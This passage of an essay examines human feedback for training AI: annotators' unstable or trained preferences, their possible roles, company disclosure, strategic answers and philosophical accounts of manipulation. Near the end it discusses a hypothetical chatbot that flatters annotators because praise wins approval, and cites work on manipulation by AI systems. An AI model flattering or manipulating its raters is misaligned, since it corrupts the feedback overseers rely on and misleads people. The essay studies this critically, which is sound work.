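The researchers also simulated panels of five annotators who decided by majority vote whether each request was harmful. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the verdict for 18.6% of requests. Their appendix lists 17 flips when the panels came only from the consistent half and 11 when they came only from the inconsistent half. The 18.6% may combine both comparisons, since 17 flips would be 18.6% of about 91 requests, while the 28 flips in total would be 18.6% of about 150.

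The ratio may not measure inconsistency. Suppose one annotator rates three requests about self-harm at 95, 90 and 93. Another rates two of them at 95 and the third, which asks how to keep a friend safe, at 10. The second annotator's ratings vary more within the theme and are lower on average, so the ratio could mark her as inconsistent and permissive when she had only read the requests more carefully. Filtering her out would remove her view about harm along with any noise.

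Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models. They also say that the assumption of stable preferences is partly true, more so for some tasks than others. They argue against carelessness as the explanation for the inconsistencies, because these persist among annotators who pass attention checks. Age, politics, education and other traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so a company couldn't solve the problem by hiring different kinds of people.

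### Asking the same moral question for days

Asking the same people identical questions repeatedly measures stability more directly. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants made 60 choices per session, in up to five sessions over as long as two weeks. Six cases came back twice in every session, with the layout shuffled to make them harder to recognise. The analysis covers the 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

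Participants saw each case six to ten times and, on average, departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. Someone answering by coin toss would depart from their most common answer about 34% to 38% of the time. Most participants therefore relied on something more stable than their mood at the time. Answers were least stable when several features favoured each patient. They were also less stable among people who considered more features and, to a smaller degree, among those who took longer to decide.

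Giving the same answer repeatedly doesn't prove that the preference already existed. Someone who works out her answer from scratch each time will repeat it if the same considerations occur to her. This would also explain why answers are less stable in cases with more considerations, since there are more ways to weigh them.

Keswani and colleagues then fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, to see whether the person's way of deciding had changed. Many people came to rely more on the feature they cared about most. They may have been getting tired, in which case their early choices represent them better, or they may have been finding out what they thought, in which case the later ones do. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't distinguish these explanations and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons.

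The instability made people harder to predict. Models trained on individuals' own choices had error rates up to 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. For the unstable group, models trained on one session also became less accurate over time in three of four tests. The participants were laypeople judging imaginary patients over a couple of weeks. Surgeons might be steadier, but there would probably be more change over several years.

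### Giving feedback can change the person who gives it

The answers in the kidney study might have drifted for many reasons. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool, at Washington University in St. Louis, directly tested one possible cause, people's knowledge that an AI would learn from their answers. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

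Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, had 213 people respond to 24 offers of between $1 and $6. The researchers told about half of them that their choices would train an AI they would meet later. This group rejected more offers of $3 or less than the other group did, but both groups accepted offers of $4 or more at the same rate. They gave up little by rejecting low offers, because the bonus was 5% of the winnings from one randomly selected round, so turning down $3 risked 15 cents.

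*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reported five studies in which people rejected more unfair offers when their choices trained an AI. People did this even when only strangers would face the AI. The researchers later invited participants back and told them their choices would no longer train anything, but those who had trained an AI earlier kept rejecting unfair offers. According to GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*, the original task took around five minutes and the second session came two or three days later.

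The ordinary player and the trainer are answering different questions, so the trainer's choice need not be a distortion of a true preference shown by the player. A player decides whether she wants $2. A trainer may also be deciding whether a machine should learn that offering $2 out of $10 is acceptable, and she can sincerely want the money without wanting the machine to learn that. This explanation fits the second session less well, because participants were again deciding only for themselves and their answers had still changed. A designer who wanted to recover their original preference would have found that asking for training data had changed it, or had at least changed how they acted.

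The researchers think people had formed a habit. People might also have wanted to stay consistent with their earlier choices, or have come to care more about fairness. The team didn't ask about motives. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool suggests that the experiment may have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

A follow-up study, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), supports that suggestion. Participants trained an AI to respond to offers. Those who expected to make offers to that AI later could have profited by accepting low offers during training, which would have taught it to accept almost any offer. They rejected low offers anyway, which the researchers interpret as a sign that they relied on intuition rather than deliberation.

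Knowing that their choices will train an AI is apparently not enough to make people reject more unfair offers. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), in *Opting In?*, gave some participants a consent notice and the option to read how an AI would use their choices. Most agreed to the training without reading further, and they behaved like people who knew nothing about it. Those who read the details rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, long and short explanations had similar effects. Because participants chose whether to read the details, those who did may already have been more concerned about fairness. Either way, a company that publishes a consent notice could end up with a dataset in which people who read the details answer differently from those who didn't, and the labels wouldn't show who had read them.

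Annotation work can also change how people see the material. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people looked for twenty techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-written dialogues. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the first 30 again. On average, they kept only 65% of their original technique labels, although the total number of labels hardly changed, from 1,821 to 1,816. The vaguer labels changed most, with "liking" kept 41% of the time.

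The annotators became more confident and somewhat faster. Their agreement with one another barely changed, rising from 0.319 to 0.327 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a difference that was not statistically significant. So their growing confidence is poor evidence that they were converging on the right answers. Psychologists and communication experts converged slightly, while parents, teachers and adolescents did not.

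Markiewicz and colleagues infer that the annotators became more competent, partly because AI models did better with the later labels. One model that saw 30 examples scored 0.536 with the later labels and 0.521 with the earlier ones. But the models were scored against labels the same 25 people had produced between the two rounds. If practice had given them a shared habit, good or bad, the later labels could match the test better without being any more accurate. Spotting flattery also depends more on recognition than on preference, so the study shows that annotators' categories shift with practice but doesn't show that their values do.

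### From unavoidable influence to acceptable influence

One could argue from these findings that since designers can't avoid influencing the answers, they may as well do it deliberately and aim for something good.

Election officials similarly have to list the candidates on a ballot in some order, and the order may affect the vote, but that doesn't entitle them to put their own candidate first. Even if designers can't avoid some influence, a particular influence is acceptable only if their aim and their way of pursuing it are acceptable. The evidence on constructed preferences can't establish that, because it concerns how people arrive at answers, not who may steer them or toward what.

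An annotator can't reasonably object just because the question influenced her, since any other question would have done so too, but she can object if the designers tried six wordings and kept the one that gave them the answer they wanted. Designers can randomise which reply comes first, much as election officials can rotate the order of names on a ballot. They can also give different wordings to different annotators and publish how the answers differ. These steps reduce the influence, or at least make it visible, though they don't make the questions neutral.

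The argument also overstates how pliable people are. In the kidney study, participants gave their usual answer at least 80% of the time on average, even though the researchers kept shuffling the layout. A designer who shapes an answer that steady is overriding a view the person already holds. Shaping the score for a polite "hello" overrides nothing, because the person has no steady view about it, but then the company has decided how a greeting should score, and it would be misleading to present the result as a human value that the company had discovered.

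If designers teach annotators to prefer candid replies, even for good reasons, the annotators' preference for those replies is no longer independent evidence that people want candour.

### When agreement rises from 60 to 85

A hypothetical company has a reward model that agrees with its annotators on 60 of 100 pairs of replies. The company gives the annotators a course based on its own guidelines, which teaches them no new facts about the topics. Afterwards, the same annotators agree with the unchanged reward model on 85 of 100 comparable pairs, and the company announces that the model captures human preferences well.

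The reward model hasn't changed, so the whole improvement comes from the annotators. If the company also used its guidelines to collect the labels used to train the reward model, the model and the annotators may agree because both follow the same document. The company would be checking its model against people it had trained to answer like the model. This is the circularity problem, and the company can't resolve it from the figure of 85, because at least three different changes could have produced that figure.

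The annotators may have become more careful, in which case 85 is closer to what they thought all along and the company's announcement is fair. They may instead have adopted a shared convention, such as taking "better" to mean "a better next step in the conversation". Their values would then be unchanged, and the reward model would fit those values only if "better" is read the company's way. Or the course may have changed their values, so that they now care more about candour. The model would then fit their new values, but it may fit everyone else's as badly as before.

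Carelessness is the easiest of these to test, because careless annotators would often contradict themselves in the old data. Suppose that careful answers agree with the reward model 85% of the time and that careless answers are coin tosses, which agree half the time. For overall agreement to fall to 60%, about 71% of the answers would have to be coin tosses, and annotators shown the same pair twice would repeat their answer only 54% of the time. If the records show that they repeated themselves 90% of the time, then only about 11% of their answers were coin tosses, and removing those would raise agreement from 60% to about 61%, so something else must explain the other 24 points.

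The other checks need new data. The table shows what each should find if a single cause were responsible for the whole rise.

| Check | Less carelessness | Shared convention | Changed values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pairs shown twice before the course | Annotators often contradict themselves | They mostly repeat themselves | They mostly repeat themselves |
| Majority vote of many untrained annotators | Comes close to 85 | Need not come close | Need not come close |
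| A differently worded question after the course | The gain remains | The gain shrinks | The gain remains |
| The original question, with no reminder, some weeks later | The gain remains if people stay careful | The gain probably fades | The gain remains |
| Choices people later make for themselves | No new direction | No new direction | They move towards what the course taught |

The majority vote works because independent slips cancel out. With the figures above, a majority of 25 untrained annotators would agree with the reward model on about 80 pairs in 100, as long as they shared the same considered view. If agreement stays near 60, carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The company would still have to find out whether the course had taught a convention or changed what people value.

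Retesting people after a delay can't distinguish a changed value from a lasting habit, and Treiman and colleagues attributed behaviour that persisted for days to habit. Testing people in new situations gives better evidence. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught* examined whether people pick up attitudes to fairness from others. It measured each person's responses to unfair offers before and after a learning phase. Each offer in these measurements supposedly came from a different stranger, so the responses reflected more than a view of one particular partner. The company could similarly record annotators' choices before the course and then test them on topics and tasks the course never mentioned.

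The company would also need a comparison group that does the same amount of annotation without taking the course. Without one, it might credit or blame the course for changes that would have happened anyway. Markiewicz and colleagues' annotators changed about a third of their labels after a few weeks of practice, though nobody had told them which labels to change.

Some of these checks are cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 annotation job, and they advise putting at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. Tracking what annotators choose for themselves is much harder, because the company would need to learn which reply a person relies on when her own back hurts, and she might reasonably decline to say.

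The results will often be mixed. Suppose the company asks its trained annotators which reply they would send to a friend, and their agreement with the reward model drops from 85 to 70 percent, while untrained annotators stay at 60 percent on both questions. Then 15 of the 25 points that separated the two groups depend on asking the question the course taught people to answer. The company could count the other 10 as better measurement only if its old retests had shown that annotators were careless enough to explain them.

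## Whose judgement an annotator is supposed to give

If the company in the last example hired its annotators to apply its guidelines, the course was ordinary job training, and the rise from 60 to 85 shows that it worked. But if the company had told the public that the annotators spoke for ordinary users, the course defeated that purpose by training them to give the company's judgement instead. Coyne observes that designers rarely say whether they want annotators to apply guidelines or represent users, and distinguishes three roles an annotator might have.

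Under extension, the annotator stands in for the designers, who can't read every reply themselves, and answers as she thinks they would. Under evidence, her answer gives the designers a reason to believe something about a fact, such as whether a reply gives the right dose of a painkiller, or about a community's opinion, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. Under authority, she helps decide how the system should behave, as a member of a group that represents the public. Unlike an expert's answer, hers counts because she is a representative rather than because of what she knows, so the designers have a reason to follow the group even when they think it is wrong.

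Nobody gains this authority just by signing up for annotation work. Coyne suggests that the group must be a random or representative sample of the population, and that the company must agree to accept its verdicts. A company's own contractors could bind it, just as independent agencies supervise the governments that set them up.

| | Extension | Evidence about facts | Evidence about public opinion | Authority |
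|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to select | People who judge as the designers do | People who know the subject | A representative sample, or people who read public opinion well | A random or representative sample |
| What to ask | Which reply fits company policy? | Is this true, given what you know? | Would most people find this offensive? | Should the system be able to say this? |
| How to check | Compare answers with the designers' own | See whether annotators agree with one another | Don't use agreement, because the public disagrees | Don't use agreement, because representatives may differ |
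| When to overrule | Whenever the designers disagree | When they have better evidence | When the sample misrepresents the public | Not merely because they disagree |

The annotators' role also affects how designers should combine their answers. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators call a joke offensive. If the annotators are stand-ins, designers can record "offensive" and treat the other 40 answers as mistakes. If they are there to show public opinion, designers should record 60%, because the split is what they wanted to measure. If they are representatives, they have in effect held a vote, and majority rule is the usual default, though a fair procedure might give extra weight to the people the joke is about.

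### What each role lets designers change

Under extension, designers can legitimately train annotators to judge as the designers would, and drop those who don't. An annotator has little reason to complain that the company ignored her own opinion if it never asked for it.

Where annotators supply evidence about facts, influence helps if it makes their answers more accurate. This can be hard to judge, because a panel can become less accurate even when every member improves. Suppose 25 annotators each judge medical claims correctly 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Their majority is then right about 98% of the time. The designers, who are right 80% of the time, train all 25 to answer exactly as they do. Each annotator is now more accurate, but the majority is right only 80% of the time because everyone makes the same mistakes. Teaching the annotators to look claims up would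 have been safer, since it wouldn't have passed on the designers' errors.

There is less room to train annotators when their answers are meant to be evidence of public opinion. If a pollster persuades people of her views before interviewing them, she measures her own persuasiveness, even if her views are better than theirs. She can still explain an unfamiliar word in the question.

Under the authority model, training annotators to match the designers defeats the purpose. Coyne calls a mixture of authority and extension flatly inconsistent. Choosing annotators who agree with the designers, calibrating them on worked examples and overriding them when they deviate all suppress the independence that gives their verdicts authority. Annotators can still be informed before they decide. Jurors hear evidence and a judge's directions on the law, and the philosopher David Estlund holds that their verdicts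 are binding partly because juries tend to reach the truth. Similarly, a company could brief a representative panel on how its chatbot works, preferably with some of its critics present.

The same instruction can therefore be proper for one question and improper for another, so Coyne recommends separating the questions. Designers can choose a chatbot's tone themselves, because it is their product and there is no fact about which tone is right. They should ask knowledgeable people about doses, consult community standards about offensiveness, and seek binding public input on whether the chatbot takes sides in a political controversy. Someone still has to decide how much to mark down an accurate reply for being cold. Coyne leaves that open, noting that the weighting itself could be a matter for extension, evidence or authority.

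### Two approaches from 2022

Two papers from 2022 describe annotation in enough detail to compare, though neither shows how the companies work today. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains how OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test that partly measured how often they agreed with the researchers. Coyne reports a soft cutoff of 75% agreement, which was fairly demanding, since researchers on an earlier summarization project had agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

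The researchers then wrote detailed instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They acknowledged that this meant "aligning to our preferences", as well as to those of the contractors and OpenAI's customers. Coyne classes the project as extension but finds it inconsistent, because the screening also tested whether applicants could recognise speech that different groups would find sensitive. That criticism seems too harsh, since designers may want annotators who stand in for them to notice what other people would find hurtful, and Coyne accepts elsewhere that designers' own preferences can include tracking other people's judgements.

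Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to reward epistemic humility, meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty, and they suspect that this instruction was partly responsible for InstructGPT's hedging. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, for example, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict it. The researchers also set different priorities for different tasks, telling contractors to put helpfulness first when producing training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

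A second group of contractors, who did not go through the screening or supply training data, preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group. They also agreed with one another slightly more often, 77% of the time compared with 73%. So the screening doesn't seem to have selected people with unusual preferences, at least for that comparison. But both groups came from the same vendors, so the result is weak evidence about the wider public.

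Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. They selected workers mainly for the quality of their conversations with the AI, without checking whether the workers' choices matched the researchers'. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking. Coyne classes this as evidence.

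When the researchers chose which workers to keep, about 20 people had produced around 80% of the data. The researchers also told the workers that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only honest replies, so the workers were not relying entirely on their own views. Coyne adds that a Slack channel for discussing hard cases diluted the workers' independent judgement. However, Bai and colleagues describe the channel as a way to ensure fair pay and hear about problems, so this objection may not hold.

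The crowdworkers and the researchers agreed on only about 63% of roughly 320 examples, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This would be a poor result if the workers were supposed to apply the researchers' judgement, but it is ambiguous if they were supposed to give their own, because they might have noticed things the researchers missed or might have been careless. The largest reward model trained on the workers' choices agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. This would be expected if carelessness explained some of the disagreement, since random errors tend to cancel out. The workers also often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work, which an instruction to click the links might have prevented.

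OpenAI told its contractors to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne thinks this would leave an annotator unsure whether to apply company policy, her own standards or the community's. Two annotators could then disagree because they were applying different standards. This may partly explain the low agreement between annotators in such projects, along with the unstable answers described in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*.

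### How much annotators decide for themselves

Detailed instructions leave gaps too. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call annotators' freedom to use their own judgement "alignment discretion", and compare it to a judge's discretion in applying the law. Suppose a company wants replies to be accurate, to refer people to experts and to reduce anxiety. One reply to a worried patient may be the most accurate, and another the most calming. The annotator has to decide which principle takes priority, and her label doesn't record the reason.

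Buyl and colleagues compared the human labels in two datasets with 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that gathered principles from the public. They asked GPT-4o which of two replies each principle favoured. In 15–20% of pairs, the principles conflicted, so the annotator had to set priorities. In others, no principle favoured either reply. The remaining pairs should have been easy, because at least one principle favoured a reply and none opposed it. Yet annotators chose the other reply in 28.9% of these pairs in Anthropic's 2022 harmlessness data, and in 14–20% of them in PKU-SafeRLHF, depending on the question.

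Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is too strong for the Anthropic data. The crowdworkers were using their own sense of harm, as Anthropic had asked them to, and had never seen the 21 principles. The researchers also treat GPT-4o's reading of each principle as correct. When GPT-4o acted as an annotator, it departed from the consensus less than 1% of the time, which mostly shows that its judgements were consistent with its own readings. They acknowledge this limitation. Reward models fitted to the Anthropic data went against the consensus 21–23% of the time, so some of the human annotators' disagreement with the consensus is probably noise.

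Their analysis also explains why tighter instructions don't eliminate discretion. More specific principles conflict less often but leave more cases uncovered, and adding principles to cover those cases creates new conflicts. A rule that accuracy always takes priority over reassurance would leave the annotator little to decide, but only because the designers would already have chosen between the two.

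Judges usually publish their reasons, and higher courts can reverse their decisions. An annotator's choice has no such review, and a system trained on it can repeat it across millions of conversations. Buyl and colleagues compare the present process to a "kangaroo court". The comparison fits annotators whom a company treats as independent judges better than stand-ins, whose employer can correct them at any time.

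### What companies disclose

D'Alonzo and colleagues propose holding RLHF to the standards of two older practices, survey research and content moderation. RLHF resembles survey research because designers choose people, ask them questions and combine the answers. Survey researchers should be able to say which population they are studying and show that a question measures what they claim it does. A question about helpfulness doesn't measure helpfulness if people mostly reward length. RLHF also resembles content moderation because it determines what a system may say. A rule learned in training is harder to inspect than a written moderation policy, since it is spread through the whole system.

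The survey standards matter most when a company claims to have learned what the public thinks. A company that only wants its own policy applied doesn't need a representative sample, because it isn't surveying anyone. The moderation standards apply in both cases, because the result affects users regardless of whose judgement it reflects. D'Alonzo and colleagues read OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onwards and concluded that current disclosure is too limited for outsiders to evaluate whether deployed systems serve people with different values.

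Other developers' documentation has similar gaps. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined public documentation for six families of language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. It was often unclear who had chosen the objectives, and developers rarely explained what should happen when objectives conflicted. They gave few details of how they selected and trained annotators, and for recent releases they didn't disclose how they had collected human feedback. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec don't fill these gaps, because they can't show what an annotator read before choosing an answer or whether the company kept that choice.

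Written principles raise the same question of roles, even when an AI makes the comparisons. Coyne argues that designers who write the principles extend their own judgement, while the AI's reading of a word such as "harmful" draws on the moral views and community standards in its training text. In Collective Constitutional AI, the AI extends the judgement of the outside group that chose the principles.

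### Passing off the designers' choices as the public's

Coyne warns of something close to what the philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham call agency laundering. A company does this if it presents a system's behaviour as the judgement of independent experts or the public, although it controlled that judgement. Suppose a company doesn't want its chatbot to discuss a strike at one of its suppliers. It tells annotators to prefer replies that avoid the subject, drops those who refuse, and then announces that annotators preferred silence. The annotators then appear to share responsibility for the company's decision.

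Laundering can also happen without a false statement, because words like "truthful" can mean several things. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 people's written descriptions of how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was by far the most common request, at 49%, but some people wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion and some wanted unpopular views. A company can accurately say that people want truthfulness and then supply whichever version it prefers. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also note that comparisons don't let annotators separate what they personally like from what they think is good for the public. A representative who is asked only which reply she prefers may therefore answer according to what she likes, not what she thinks is good for the public.

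The strongest defence of the designers is that somebody has to make these choices, and the public is better off knowing who. Coyne notes that companies have a legitimate interest in how their products speak, and that extension keeps them responsible for any harm. Outsiders can also criticise a published instruction more easily than the unexplained hunches of several dozen contractors. Anthropic's 2022 approach sounds more respectful of annotators, but it left contested questions about harm largely to a small group whom the public hadn't chosen and whose reasons nobody recorded.

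This is a good defence of instructing annotators openly, and it largely clears the InstructGPT paper, which stated whose preferences the system followed. It doesn't defend a company that keeps its instructions private, or one that trains annotators to follow its policy and then cites their agreement as public support. Coyne adds that extension risks elitism and paternalism, because a few designers decide for everyone. That risk is minor when they are choosing a chatbot's tone, but serious when they are deciding how it handles political disputes.

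Outsiders could ask what the company would have done if the annotators had given an answer it disliked. If the company would have retrained or replaced them, the annotators were giving the designers' judgement, even if the announcement said otherwise.

### Annotators who try to steer the system

Annotators can influence designers too. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues, 2026) studies people who misreport their preferences to pull a system towards what they want. Suppose three annotators rate from 0 to 10 how readily a chatbot should send people to a doctor. Their honest answers are 3, 4 and 8, and the company uses the average, 5. If the third annotator answers 10 instead, the average rises to about 5.7, closer to the 8 she wants.

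If the company used the middle answer, the result would be 4 whether she said 8 or 10. She could change it only by answering below 4, which would move it further from her own view. A procedure like this, in which nobody can gain by misreporting, is called strategyproof. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite earlier work showing that standard RLHF is not strategyproof.

Wojtowicz and colleagues describe two kinds of procedure that give people no reason to misreport their preferences. In voting by issues, people say only which side they favour on each question, so they can't exaggerate how strongly they feel. In a random dictatorship, a lottery picks one participant and the system follows her preferences, so lying could only hurt her. A company wouldn't have to run the lottery for each decision, because a single system can have the same average effect on people's welfare. These results assume that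 each person's preferences are a weighted sum of measurable features, which is a considerable simplification for conversation. Wojtowicz and colleagues don't consider strategic answers a major problem for chatbots yet, but they expect them to matter more as AI systems make more consequential decisions.

Whether a strategic answer is cheating depends on the annotator's role. If the company hired the annotator to apply its policy or to report what most people think, a strategic answer isn't what it asked for. But an annotator who serves as a representative is supposed to influence the system, so participants in the fairness experiments who rejected low offers in order to teach an AI were arguably doing what a representative should. Exaggeration is harder to excuse, because it takes influence away from the other representatives.

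An annotator may also misreport to keep her job, giving the answer she thinks the researchers want because she expects the company to drop people who disagree with it. Under extension, giving that answer is the work she was hired to do. Under evidence or authority, the company gets its own opinion back and may mistake it for hers. Taking the middle answer or holding a lottery wouldn't prevent this, because she isn't trying to change what the system does.

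## What separates manipulation from instruction and persuasion

A company that hires annotators to apply its policy can fairly train them to apply it, but it shouldn't get the same labels by lying to them or exploiting their guilt. What designers may do to influence an annotator's answers therefore depends partly on her role and partly on how the influence works on her. Influence that is wrong because of how it works is usually called manipulation.

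Philosophers disagree about which kinds of influence count as manipulation and whether manipulation is wrong by definition. In his survey of the debate, Robert Noggle reports that most philosophers prefer to define manipulation first and then ask when it is wrong (*The Ethics of Manipulation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026). On some accounts, then, an influence can be manipulative and still be justified, or even harmless.

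### Five accounts

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as influencing someone's decisions "intentionally and covertly" by exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. The influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting her. Persuasion and coercion are open by comparison. A persuader offers reasons she can weigh, and a coercer leaves her only one sensible option. A manipulator can lie, but can also exploit a bias without saying anything false. Susser and colleagues don't consider a nutrition label manipulative, but they think a cafeteria plausibly manipulates its customers when it puts healthy food at eye level, because this is meant to work outside their awareness.

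Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that some manipulation is open. In an example he takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his adult daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She feels guilty and cancels the trip, though he hid nothing. Klenk also points out that if manipulation must be covert, a car salesman no longer counts as manipulating a buyer who sees through his trick, even though he did what he would have done to a more trusting customer. Susser and colleagues can partly answer this, since they say the attempt to hide is what matters most and a failed attempt can still be objectionable, but their answer doesn't cover the father, who never tried to hide anything.

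In 1996, Noggle proposed a different account, in which manipulative action is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters less to the choice. Philosophers dispute whose standard applies. A designer who sincerely teaches annotators a mistaken medical claim hasn't manipulated them if the standard is the influencer's own, but may have if it is objective.

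Other accounts focus on reasoning. Taken literally, "bypassing reason" covers little beyond subliminal messages and hypnosis, so most writers use a looser definition. In *Defining Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) describes manipulation as influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". He offers eight versions of this definition, some of which require trickery or exclude lies, and doubts that any single one covers every case. He admits that the version without trickery is a little too broad, because you can condescend to people without manipulating them. Massimo Renzo holds that manipulators exploit a person's reasoning rather than bypass it, so that her own deliberation produces the result they want.

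On the pressure account, manipulation lies between persuasion and coercion. Faden, Beauchamp and King describe a patient who isn't convinced that he needs a drug but takes it because his doctor will be upset if he doesn't. Kligman and Culver say that pressure becomes coercion when the incentives are too strong to reasonably expect a rational person to resist. Most of these philosophers claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation. In 2025 Noggle tried to unify pressure and trickery by arguing that both induce mistakes. Someone who gives in to nagging against her better judgement has made a mistake about what to do, much as someone who falls for a lie has made one about the facts.

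On Klenk's own account, someone manipulates a person if they aim to get her to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregard whether that method reveals to her any reasons she has for it. A salesman who sincerely believes that a car suits the buyer still manipulates her if he disregards whether his pitch shows her why it does. Klenk first called this disregard carelessness, but changed the word to indifference in Klenk (2024), *Rethinking Manipulation*, because many manipulators plan carefully. He also dropped the requirement of a conscious intention, so an influence can be manipulative if its function is to affect people and the goal of revealing reasons doesn't explain its form. By this definition, a great deal of influence is manipulation, including much of what parents do with small children, and Klenk doesn't think all of it is wrong.

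### Seven ways to influence an annotator

The table applies these accounts to seven things that might happen to an annotator. Entries beginning with "if" give the condition under which the case would count as manipulation under that account.

| Case | Hidden influence | Faulty belief, desire or emotion | Undermined reasoning | Pressure | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An open instruction to judge decisions and not outcomes | No | No | No | No | Not if it explains why |
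| A reworded question with no explanation | If it exploits a framing effect | If it draws attention to something less relevant | If it hinders reflection | No | If designers chose it only because it works |
| A fact-check beside an answer | No | If it misleads | If it misleads | No | If designers chose it only because it works |
| Pay only for matching the designers' labels | No | No | Rarely | Yes | Arguably |
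| A course arguing for one moral view | No | If the teachers know the arguments are bad | If it shuts out objections | If disagreement costs people work | If designers chose the arguments only because they work |
| Emotional material chosen to shift what annotators care about | If its purpose is hidden | If the emotion doesn't fit the facts | Often | No | Usually |
| A chatbot that flatters annotators | Usually, if a chatbot can intend anything | If the praise is false | Usually | Slightly | Yes |

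The accounts come closest to agreeing about the honest instruction and the honest fact-check. But even an accurate fact-check can be manipulative, because someone chooses which facts to show and how to word them. Sunstein imagines officials warning people that their risk of dying from heart disease will triple, when it would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. He counts this as manipulation, though a mild and possibly justified kind. A note telling annotators that a reply "triples the risk" of missing a serious illness could be accurate and manipulative in the same way. Accurate notes could also be manipulative if they appeared only beside replies the company wants annotators to reject.

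Klenk's account goes further. In an example from the philosopher Moti Gorin, a politician gives voters sound arguments only because they win votes. Klenk thinks the politician manipulates the voters. By the same reasoning, a company that showed annotators fair and relevant fact-checks only because these changed their labels would be manipulating them with the truth. It is hard to see what the annotator could complain about, since she received a relevant fact and could weigh it freely. The charge has more force as a criticism of the company, which would presumably drop the fact-checks once they stopped changing labels.

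Accounts of manipulation disagree most about paying annotators to match the designers' labels. An annotator who is paid only when her labels match knows how she is being influenced. She can still think the reassuring reply is better and mark the candid one for the money. Philosophers sometimes distinguish manipulating a person from manipulating her situation. In Joel Rudinow's example, a man fakes a suicidal crisis to get into a psychiatric ward. A police officer believes him. The psychiatrist doesn't, but her hospital's rules require her to admit him on the officer's word. Much like those rules, the pay scheme changes what the annotator does without changing what she thinks.

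A company that pays an annotator to write a certain label openly gives her a reason to write it, but no reason to think the reply better. Claudia Mills wouldn't call this manipulation, because she would keep the word for tampering with how someone thinks. A theorist who treats manipulation as a form of pressure probably would, particularly if the annotator needs the money. On Noggle's newer account, the payment is manipulative only if she takes it against her own better judgement, and someone with rent to pay may be making no mistake. On Klenk's account, it depends on what the company wanted to change.

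The course is easier to judge. None of the accounts gives much reason to object to it if the teachers believe their own arguments, present the main objections and let annotators disagree without losing work. On Mills's account, a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones, and a teacher who knowingly hides a decisive objection comes close to doing that. A final test that annotators must pass to keep their jobs adds pressure. Whether a company should change its annotators' moral views at all, even by honest argument, is a separate question.

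Suppose the company instead shows annotators a film about a patient who died after a chatbot told him not to worry. An appeal to emotion isn't automatically manipulative. Noggle says that graphic pictures of the effects of smoking need not be manipulative, even if people learn nothing new from them. Sunstein describes a girl who cries when her mother says she will miss the school play. If the tears are sincere, the mother learns something she ought to consider. Noggle's 1996 test is whether the fear fits the danger. The film may correct complacency if such deaths are common, but it makes annotators more afraid than they should be if the deaths are extremely rare. But if the company tried ten films and kept the one that moved the ratings furthest, it meets Klenk's condition even if the fear fits the danger.

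### The flattering chatbot, and whether it needs to intend anything

Most of these accounts assume a manipulator with intentions, which makes the chatbot hard to classify. One can say that it only does something similar to manipulation, or that the designers manipulate people by taking too little care over what it learns to do. Klenk's later account avoids this problem. If the chatbot praises annotators because praise wins approval, then the goal of showing them reasons doesn't explain the praise.

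*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines manipulation that designers never intended. It describes incentive, intent, covertness and harm as features that a definition of manipulation might use, but doesn't offer a definition.

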